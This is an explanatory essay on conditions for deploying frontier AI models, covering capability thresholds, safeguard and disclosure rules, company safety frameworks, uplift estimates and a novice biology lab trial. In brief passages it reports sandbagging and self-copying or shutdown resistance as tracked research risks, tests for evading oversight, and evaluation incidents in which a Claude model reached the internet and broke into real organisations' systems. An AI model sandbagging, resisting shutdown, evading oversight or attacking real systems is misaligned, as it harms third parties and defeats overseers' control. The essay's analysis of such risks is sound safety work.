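# Evaluation metrics and disclosure of risk monitoring as conditions for deploying frontier AI

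## What it means to make deployment depend on test results and disclosure

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of them and have so far largely decided for themselves when a new model is ready for use. Many researchers and governments, and several of the companies, want that decision to depend on conditions that outsiders can inspect. The developer would evaluate the model against defined measures before release and disclose how it monitors the model for signs of harm, both during testing and afterwards.

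The harms at issue are large. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three most common concerns in the policies were that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, help someone mount cyberattacks, or automate AI research and so speed up AI development. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets the threshold for a "catastrophic risk" at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

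### Models, evaluations and stages of deployment

Frontier models can be defined relative to other models or by a fixed threshold. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines them as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. New York's law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later training by the developer, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The relative definition adjusts as models improve, but people can disagree about whether it covers a given model. The fixed threshold mostly avoids that dispute, though it will exclude a model that is just as capable but took less computation to train.

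An evaluation, or "eval", is a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes one as a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators judge a model's responses against defined criteria. An evaluation metric is the resulting number, such as the share of tasks the model completed. Some evaluations measure what a model can do when nothing restricts it. Others measure whether its safeguards work, often through red-teaming, in which testers try to get round the safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play or repeated questioning. A third kind looks for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as attacking systems outside its assigned task. OpenAI concedes that nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter, so all of these evaluations are proxies for how it will behave in use.

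Deployment means putting a model to use, and it usually happens in stages:

- **Internal use.** The developer's own staff run the model on their own work, which may include building the next model.
- **Limited access.** Chosen customers or testers can use it.
- **Public release.** Anyone can use it through an app or a paid connection, while the model itself stays on computers that the developer controls.
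- **Open weights.** The developer publishes the weights, the long list of numbers that training produced, and anyone can then download the model, run it and alter it.

For safety, the most important difference between these stages is how much the developer can undo. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, close accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to copies of the model once the weights are public. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that people can often restore a dangerous ability that a developer has tried to remove, for instance by training the model a little further. Evidence that would justify a hosted release may therefore do very little to justify releasing the weights.

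Internal use raises a different problem because it may not count as deployment at all. The text of SB 53 given by Counsel Stack defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes giving an outsider access mainly for testing. A company could run a model in-house for months without having deployed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a developer's published safety framework must also assess catastrophic risk from internal use. Still, a condition on release does nothing about harm that occurs before release. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make those decisions than about public releases.

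### Three different conditions

"No release unless the model passes its safety tests" sounds like one demand. It can mean at least three.

A **capability ceiling** forbids release if the model is too good at something dangerous. A **safeguard condition** allows release of a model above that ceiling, provided the developer shows that its safeguards are good enough. A **disclosure condition** requires the developer to publish its evidence, whatever it shows.

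An invented model, Kestrel, shows how the conditions differ. Its developer switches off the safeguards and has it attempt 100 simulated break-ins to company networks, of which it completes 34. Testers then switch the safeguards on and send 1,000 disguised requests for help with an attack, and Kestrel helps with 6. Suppose the ceiling is 25 break-ins out of 100. The safeguard condition applies to any model that exceeds 25 and allows it to help with at most 10 requests in 1,000. The disclosure condition requires the developer to publish both results before release. The table applies each condition separately, first to Kestrel as described and then with some of the facts changed.

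| Break-ins completed | Harmful requests helped | Results public? | Ceiling | Safeguard condition | Disclosure condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 of 100 | 6 of 1,000 | Yes | Blocks | Permits | Permits |
| 34 of 100 | 40 of 1,000 | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Permits |
| 34 of 100 | 6 of 1,000 | No | Blocks | Permits | Blocks |
| 18 of 100 | 40 of 1,000 | No | Permits | Permits | Blocks |

Kestrel would meet the disclosure condition even with unreliable safeguards and the ability to carry out a third of the break-ins, as long as the developer disclosed this. If nobody wrote the report, it would fail the condition even if it were weak and probably harmless.

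The developer of a blocked model also has different work to do under each condition. To get under the ceiling, it must make Kestrel worse at break-ins or keep it in-house. A better filter will not help, since the testers measure ability with the filters off. To meet the safeguard condition, the developer can improve the filter. To meet the disclosure condition, it needs only to publish the required information.

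A ceiling does not depend on safeguards withstanding attack, but it also keeps useful abilities off the market (a model that can find holes in a network can help the network's owner close them). A safeguard condition keeps those abilities available but relies on the safeguards to prevent misuse. Disclosure does not stop anything by itself, but nobody yet knows where to draw the other two lines, and published evidence is supposed to make the next rule better. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes this as an evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait.

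Weak testing or reporting can also undermine each condition. If testers make little effort to find out what Kestrel can do, it scores below the ceiling and doesn't trigger the safeguard condition either. If the red-teamers are mediocre, the safeguards look better than they are. A vague report satisfies a disclosure rule unless the rule specifies what the report must contain.

Real policies mix the conditions. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, set a ceiling that depended on safeguards. As quoted in METR's March 2025 edition, OpenAI could deploy only models with a "post-mitigation" score of "medium" or below. That score took safeguards into account, so better ones could in principle bring a model back under the ceiling. The second version of the framework, which METR quoted that December, is more openly a safeguard condition. OpenAI will not deploy a model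 with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For "Critical" capability, the next level up, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Most discussion of release conditions leaves out this internal stage.

### From Seoul to the company policies

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy of this kind appeared that September. Six companies (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) then published outlines of their safety policies for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted later that year. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* came with a list of suggested practices, which the government described as a point of reference, not mandatory policy.

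At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to something closer to a promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and say what it planned to do if a model reached them. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

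This is mainly a condition about safeguards, but it also requires disclosure. The companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried all this out, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would share what they withheld with trusted parties such as their home governments. The exception is broad, and each company decides when it applies. Each company also sets its own thresholds, with government input "as appropriate", though the UK government text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them.

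The companies were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen, and by late 2025 twelve of the twenty had published the kind of safety policy they had promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, listed six companies that had published nothing, including Mistral and Zhipu, and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published different or narrower documents.

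What did the twelve have in common? When METR (2024) first made the comparison there were only three detailed policies to read, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they shared a core of four elements. All had capability thresholds. All had measures to secure the model's weights against theft, since a thief who copies the weights escapes every safeguard on the hosted version. All had deployment mitigations, such as limits on access, to prevent misuse of the model. And all stated conditions for halting if those measures fell short. Around this core the three policies also shared plans for tests that bring out a model's full ability, for the timing of those tests, for oversight, and for updating the policy itself. That makes nine elements if a halt to deployment and a halt to development count separately, and in 2025 METR checked the newer policies for the same nine. METR's count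 from December 2025 covers all twelve policies:

| Element | Policies that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out full capability | 7 |
| Stated timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Accountability (internal or external oversight) | 12 |
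| A process for updating the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies promise mitigations, but three (Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA) do not commit to holding back a deployment when mitigations are not ready. Five do not commit to tests that bring out a model's full ability, and without such tests a model can easily score below a threshold. These counts cover written commitments and are not evidence of what the companies did.

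### The position in late 2026

Company policies remain voluntary, except that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Developers still choose its contents, including the thresholds. Before deployment, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. *United States*, by the lawyer Tam, describes a federal preference for voluntary safeguards and bills that Congress has yet to pass. In Britain, the AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers, but hopes to help establish good practice that could later feed into formal standards.

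Existing law relies heavily on disclosure, but some officials want to go further. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and have the power to order a dangerous model shut down (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law.

Developers also do not share a metric on which a government could build a standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that company frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clarity about who decides. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to audit yet. She writes that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could show to be true or false, and that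 there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a common score based on how well a model predicts text, but PYMNTS, in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, reported objections from people at Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

Aviation has a more settled measure of risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American standard that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, that is one failure in twenty years. The Federal Aviation Administration, not the aircraft makers, sets the figure, and it refers directly to the accident people want to avoid. A capability threshold refers to an earlier step, what a model could help someone do. It leaves out how many people would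 try and what other obstacles they would face. Developers have a decent reason to use capability thresholds anyway, since the worst AI harms have little or no accident record from which to estimate a rate, and a capability can at least be tested before anyone gets hurt. But a reader who learns that Kestrel completed 34 break-ins out of 100 still cannot say how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

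## Turning a feared harm into a threshold that can be tested

Because a developer cannot test whether a model will kill a thousand people, it has to work back from that harm to a particular task it can test the model on under set conditions. Someone must specify which harm matters, what prevents it now, which task represents that obstacle, how to score the task, and what score is too high.

### From the harm to a score

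Describing the harm largely means deciding how bad it has to be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI sets it at more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), and California's law sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An attack that killed 500 people and did no other damage would meet xAI's and California's thresholds but not OpenAI's. Definitions can differ even within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU's AI Act, notes that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk".

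The next step, which developers call threat modelling, is to find out what stops people from causing the harm today. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, describes the usual methods: workshops with biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists, tabletop exercises, forecasts, and studies of comparable technologies. Identifying the obstacle matters because help with a step that was already easy adds little danger. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, sets no nuclear threshold because Meta thinks the difficulty of getting the material holds people back far more than a lack of expert information. Its biological and chemical scenarios do depend on expertise. In one of them, a small group with little or moderate skill acquires enough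 science to manage a complex laboratory workflow, so Meta looks for abilities such as PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality and the ability to explain technical work to non-experts.

Evaluators usually have to test a model on a task easier than the harm they fear. One of Meta's cyber scenarios involves flaws in popular software that an expert team would need a month or more to find. Meta begins with much simpler "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model might have to break into a single weakly defended machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A model that fails these puzzles is unlikely to manage the month-long job, so they are useful for ruling models out, but success is poor evidence that a model is dangerous. Meta therefore gives models that do well harder tests, such as attacking a network of several machines with standard defences or finding a serious flaw in a large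 body of real code.

A metric then turns the attempts into a number. Meta uses pass@10, the chance that the model succeeds at least once in ten independent tries, which suits the threat because an attacker can often try again and needs to get in only once. If the chance of success on each try is *p*, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10

Meta runs harder tests if a model scores 75% in any category of puzzle, with several tries allowed at each puzzle. If all the puzzles were equally hard, a model could reach that score with a success rate per try (*p*) of only about 13%. If Meta allowed only one try, the model would need to be almost six times as reliable to reach the same score. Readers therefore need to know how many tries a safety policy allows to interpret its percentage threshold.

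A model that reaches 75% gets a provisional "High" rating, and Meta will not deploy it in that setting until the harder tests are finished. The rating becomes firm if, for example, the model gets through at least one realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets "alert thresholds" a little below the real ones, because a model could improve enough to cross a real threshold between two assessments.

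OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if it can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for harm. It keeps a separate research list for capabilities that fail this or another requirement. The list includes "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly in tests) and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. Items on it have no High or Critical level. That is reasonable in a policy built around testing, but even a large risk can then go without a threshold because nobody knows how to measure it.

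Meta's thresholds for loss of human control concern the means of control, such as the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it in operation. Meta does not try to list the eventual harms, many of which it considers unforeseeable. One early test measures whether a model can consistently finish software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. Another checks whether it can carry out a competing side task without doing much worse on the main one. These abilities can be tested, but a successful side task is much further removed from a catastrophe than a working exploit is from a cyberattack.

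### Where duties begin and where release becomes acceptable

Most company frameworks contain two kinds of threshold. The first, which the Frontier Model Forum calls an **enabling capability threshold**, is an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without further safeguards. When a model crosses it, the developer must examine the risk more closely and probably add safeguards, though harm will not necessarily follow. The second, an **acceptable training or deployment threshold**, determines whether training or deployment of a model with that ability can go ahead once the safeguards are in place.

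For the invented model Kestrel, the limit on break-ins was the capability threshold, and the limit on harmful requests was the acceptance threshold. A model that is acceptable in one setting may not be in another, because its safeguards, users and available tools change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to outsiders, to determine whether the protections are sufficient for the access the model will have.

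The Forum favors this "if-then" arrangement mainly because it lets a developer put off the expense of heavy safeguards until a model has the ability they guard against, while knowing in advance what will oblige it to build them. But the "then" has to be specific, and in the policies the Forum surveyed it mostly wasn't. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms. Even a reader who knew everything about a model's safeguards could not tell from these words whether the company would release it.

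Meta has since published example numerical criteria for models above its "moderate" level. Such a model would have to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a set that touches on biological weapons, and at least 40% when testers use a typical range of attacks on the safeguards. Meta may raise these figures for riskier models. Under those attacks, a model could give unsafe answers to 60% of the requests and still meet the criteria. Meta does not derive either figure from an amount of harm it would tolerate, so outsiders can check whether a model met the standard but not whether the standard is adequate.

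### More dangerous than what?

Many thresholds refer to "uplift", which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. Measuring uplift requires deciding which existing tools to include in the comparison.

A **fixed historical baseline** always uses the tools available at the same past date. OpenAI compares a novice using its model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. Every model faces the same comparison, so a slow rise in danger is visible. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a developer bound by such a baseline may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Such a baseline is also a problem when an equally dangerous model is already free to download, because holding back a second one may greatly disadvantage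 its developer while protecting almost nobody.

**Marginal risk** is the danger a model adds to what is already available. It seems to suit release decisions because it measures what would change if the model came out. Its weakness is what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a hypothetical rule let each new model raise an attacker's chance of success by no more than 10% over the best model already public. After ten releases, the chance could be 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times what it was, even if every developer followed the rule. One careless release also raises the baseline for everyone else.

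Companies tend to use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and marginal risk to decide whether they can release it anyway. Google's misuse thresholds, for example, are based on uplift over a world without generative AI, but when Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. Google reasons in its framework that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own model probably adds little risk. Stelling and colleagues found that Google introduced this comparison for deployment decisions in version 3.0 of the framework, in September 2025.

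The other clauses of this kind have more conditions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI may relax its safeguard requirements if another company has verifiably released a similar system without comparable protection. It must first confirm rigorously that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, disclose the change publicly, and keep better safeguards than the rival has. Anthropic's policy at the time used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment and had a similar clause for safeguards, with a promise to argue for regulation if it invoked the clause. Public disclosure at least lets people see requirements being loosened. Keeping better safeguards than the rival is weaker protection than it sounds, because a company could do so and still be reckless if the rival's safeguards were poor enough.

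It would help if developers published both comparisons, because the fixed one shows how much the total danger has changed and the marginal one shows how much danger a given release would add.

### How four companies word their thresholds

The table shortens the current wording for three risks that most of the companies cover. OpenAI's entries come from the April 2025 version of its framework. OpenAI was rewriting that framework by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*) but still applied its Critical cyber threshold that September. Google's "Critical Capability Levels" mark a risk of severe harm, and the "Tracked Capability Levels" it added in April 2026 cover significant but less severe harm. Anthropic's thresholds come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it revised in February 2026.

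| Risk | Threshold | What the model must do | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help to create known threats, against a 2021 baseline | None |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering with no human involved | None |
| | Google, Tracked | Help modestly resourced actors enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None |
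| | Google, Critical | Help them enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
| | Anthropic, CB-1 | Give significant help with known weapons | None |
| | Anthropic, CB-2 | Give significant help with new kinds of weapon | None |
| | Meta, High | Substantially contribute to a listed attack scenario | None |
| Cyberattack | OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or find and exploit relevant flaws automatically | None |
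| | OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | None |
| | Google, Critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
| | Meta, High | For example, complete a realistic network attack undetected | 1 success in 10 tries, after 75% on the puzzles |
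| AI research | OpenAI, High | Match the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as assistant, against a 2024 baseline | None |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a generation of progress in a fraction of the 2024 time | One fifth, for several months |
| | Google, Critical (acceleration) | Speed up AI progress substantially from historical rates | None |
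| | Google, Critical (automation) | Fully automate any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at similar cost | None |
| | Anthropic | Speed up AI research | 2×, sustained |
| | Meta, advanced test | Do a senior research engineer's work, or speed up AI progress substantially | New benchmarks exhausted within 6 months |

No biological or chemical threshold contains a number, and neither does any of Google's. The numbers are mostly in thresholds for AI research, probably because a company can time its own progress and has records to compare it with. These numbers also differ between companies. A sustained threefold speedup in research would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's timing test for Critical. Whether it crossed Google's would depend on what "substantially" means. An earlier version of the Google text gave "2x" as an example, measured against the rates of 2020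 to 2024, but Stelling and colleagues record that version 3.0 removed it.

Another drawback of timing tests is that they detect a speed-up only after it has happened. OpenAI's test requires several months of rapid progress, and the model causing it is presumably in use inside the company during that time. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research scientist, but the leading indicator has no numerical threshold.

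Everywhere else the decision depends on words like "meaningful" and "reasonably hardened". When OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its model Astra, it cited internal evaluations "in addition to expert assessments". Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A threshold that relies on judgment can still be clear. Google's automation level contains no figure, but people inside the company could probably agree on whether a model had taken over all of a team's work.

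The wording of a threshold also determines how to treat unclear test results. Most of these thresholds apply if a model *can* do something, so on a strict reading a model with unclear results stays below the threshold. Google's Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness (a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out facts about its own setting) applies once Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control, so unclear results put the model above the threshold. When the tests are weak, this choice of wording may well affect more models than exactly where a numerical threshold is set.

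How strict a threshold is also depends on what the developer must do when a model reaches it. Until April 2026, Meta's higher levels applied to models that would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario, meaning that the model was the essential factor. Meta then changed the main standard to "substantially contribute", which covers more models because the model need only be a material factor. The same revision weakened the required response from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at the Critical level, and from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" at the High level. OpenAI's April 2025 text still calls for a halt to development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

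Policies often omit how a developer would establish that a model has reached a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, objects that the framework contains almost nothing on the evaluations themselves, and raises particular concern about the cyber thresholds. OpenAI reports its tests in the system cards it publishes with each model. Meta's framework comes closer to specifying a score, though it also leaves many tests to be chosen later.

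### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI tried to measure how much companies commit to in the twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit. They assessed the frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion was scored from 0% to 100%, with lower marks for wording that used "may" rather than "will". The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One researcher scored each part, and two others reviewed every score.

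The median was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere was last with 8%. A company that adopted the best rival practice on each criterion would score 54%. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from choice more than from a lack of knowledge.

Setting thresholds is part of risk analysis, where even the hypothetical company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach only 39%. One criterion is whether a company sets quantitative risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that show when a risk has reached a given level. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on it. OpenAI did better, partly because of its one-fifth figure for AI research. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical standards that its safeguards against misuse must meet, and none stated a risk tolerance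 that combined a harm's severity with its likelihood.

These scores need to be read with care, partly because the study covers older texts, including Anthropic's policy before its February 2026 revision and Meta's before its new figures appeared. It grades what companies wrote, not what they did, and it gives credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. The criteria follow a framework that one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had proposed earlier, and SaferAI helped write the G42 policy that came third, which the study discloses. A reader who thinks aviation is a poor model for AI will not find a score of 18% very worrying. The finding on quantitative indicators depends less on the comparison with aviation, since anyone can check that the documents contain few numbers.

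### Does a number make a threshold objective?

People who want more numbers in safety policies often say that numbers are more objective than words. A hypothetical example shows how far this is true.

Suppose that 50 groups a year attempt a type of attack and 0.02% of them succeed, which is 0.01 successes a year, or one a century. Suppose also that a tenth of the groups, five a year, get help from a new model, and that society will tolerate at most 0.002 extra successes a year, or one every five hundred years. How much can the model raise those five groups' success rate without exceeding that limit?

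Without the model, the five groups would have 5 × 0.0002 = 0.001 successes a year between them. If the model multiplies their chance of success by *u*, the extra successes come to 0.001 × (*u* − 1). Keeping this at or below 0.002 means that *u* can be at most 3. In general,

maximum uplift = 1 + *T* / (*N* × *a* × *p*)

where *T* is the tolerated number of extra successes a year, *N* the number of groups, *a* the share that get help and *p* their chance of success without it. The developer can now write "no more than threefold uplift" into its policy and run a trial to see whether the model complies.

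The figure of 50 groups was a guess, however. The next table changes only that.

| Groups a year | Groups with help | Their yearly successes without the model | Maximum uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.0002 | 11× |
| 50 | 5 | 0.001 | 3× |
| 250 | 25 | 0.005 | 1.4× |

Suppose a trial finds that the model doubles people's success. The model passes comfortably if 50 groups are planning such attacks and fails if 250 are. There is no register of these groups, so experts could easily disagree by that much. A fivefold error in the share of groups that get help, or in their usual chance of success, would move the limit just as far. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that when developers do quantify these risks, they often rely on expert consultation and not on historical data.

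If the trial is sound, the number therefore provides an objective test of whether a model has crossed the threshold, but where the threshold sits still depends on guesses about attackers and on a moral choice, the 0.002, which testing cannot supply. The Forum says that deciding on acceptable risk requires public discussion and a range of viewpoints. Stelling and colleagues found that almost no company described seeking outside guidance on its risk tolerance.

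A threshold stated in words depends on the same guesses as a numerical one, but only the people applying it can see them. Google's biological threshold, for example, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, so whoever applies the threshold needs some estimate of how many people would try an attack and how often they would succeed.

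The best reply in defense of numbers comes from Stelling and colleagues, who argue that a company without a stated risk tolerance still has one, implicit in the safeguards it chooses, but that outsiders have trouble examining it. They add that a stated tolerance makes later weakening visible. People could see that Google had dropped the "2x" from its old framework, even though the figure may have been a poor one and Google may have had good reasons to drop it. If the framework had said "substantially" from the start, Google could have changed its interpretation of the word without changing the text.

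Writing down the assumptions also lets people see which disagreements matter. In the example, an official who believes there are 250 groups would set the uplift limit at 1.4, while a developer who believes there are 10 would set it at 11. They don't need to resolve this if the trial shows an uplift of 1.2, because the model passes under both limits, or 12, because it fails under both. The number of groups decides the outcome only when the uplift is between 1.4 and 11, and then they would do better to look for evidence about attackers than to test the model again.

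## Testing for dangerous capabilities and reading the results

Measuring uplift directly means giving one group of people a model, withholding it from another and comparing how the two groups do. Such trials take months, and developers usually want an answer sooner. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) think trials with people should become standard practice. They observe that safety evaluations today rely mostly on fixed question sets, outside annotators and red-teaming. These methods are cheaper, but they measure something further from the harm.

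### Questions, experts, agents and people

Question sets cost the least to run. A program gives the model each question and checks the answer against a key, so a developer can repeat the test on every version it trains and anyone can compare two models. But a right answer is limited evidence of what a model can do. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks readers to name the capital of Laos, and then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who can't name it will still pick correctly. She makes the same point about biology, where a model that spots errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may still be no use to someone whose experiment has failed.

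The research group Epoch AI examined developers' biology tests and concluded that they give no strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, mainly because the tests reveal so little. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stronger precautions. That logic seems right to me, because tests too weak to show that a model is dangerous can't show that it is safe either.

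In expert red-teaming, a specialist questions the model without a fixed list of questions. The specialist can follow up interesting answers and try new approaches, and so may find dangers nobody had listed. However, the result is usually a judgment rather than a rate, and another expert might judge differently. The expert can also use knowledge that a novice lacks, for example to notice when the model is wrong, so a worrying session does not show that a novice could get as far.

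In an agent task, as Anthropic describes it, evaluators give the model tools, a task and an environment, the model works in a loop of reasoning and tool calls, and a grader checks the outcome. This closely resembles a real cyberattack, which also consists of actions on computers, but for biology it leaves out the laboratory work.

Agent tests can also do damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases, found in a review of its cyber test records, in which a Claude model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company has since hardened its test environments and temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access. These precautions make the tests less realistic, because testers cannot observe how a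 model would use the internet if it has no access.

All these tests measure what a model can do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the term "safety eval" for tests of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm when it receives a given request. A model may be able to do something dangerous but nearly always refuse. Low scores on the two kinds of test therefore mean different things, and a developer that reports a "safety score" needs to say whether it measured capability or likelihood of harm.

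### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help beginners with hands-on biology. In the summer of 2025, the researchers brought 153 people into a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

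The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI models, but nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to choose. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

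The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so, compared with five of the 76 without them.

| Completed all three core tasks | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Prediction by experts and forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
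| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Almost everybody failed, which left very little to compare, so this result does not prove that the models did not help. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few completions would have had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

To get more out of the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which gave an estimated uplift of about 1.4 for a typical task. On the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) and 2.62 (a large help), and an 85.5% probability that access to AI helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, when they had seen how few people finished, so it deserves somewhat less trust than one they had committed to beforehand.

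Other results point to a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21.

Models that beat experts on biology questions gave beginners little help, perhaps partly because they often supplied wrong DNA sequences and materials, which a beginner may not know enough to notice. Forty percent of the AI group also never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. Hong and colleagues leave open how much of the gap comes from tests that overstate what models offer beginners, and how much from beginners not having learned to use the models well.

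A regulator could compare the trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62 with the limits in the earlier example of groups planning attacks, where the highest tolerable uplift was 3 if there were 50 such groups and 1.4 if there were 250. The mid-2025 models would fall under the first limit, but the interval includes 1.4, so the trial would not settle whether they fall under the second. Even this comparison assumes that uplift on a laboratory task carries over to a whole attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and let people do them separately, and they warn against treating the result as a worst case.

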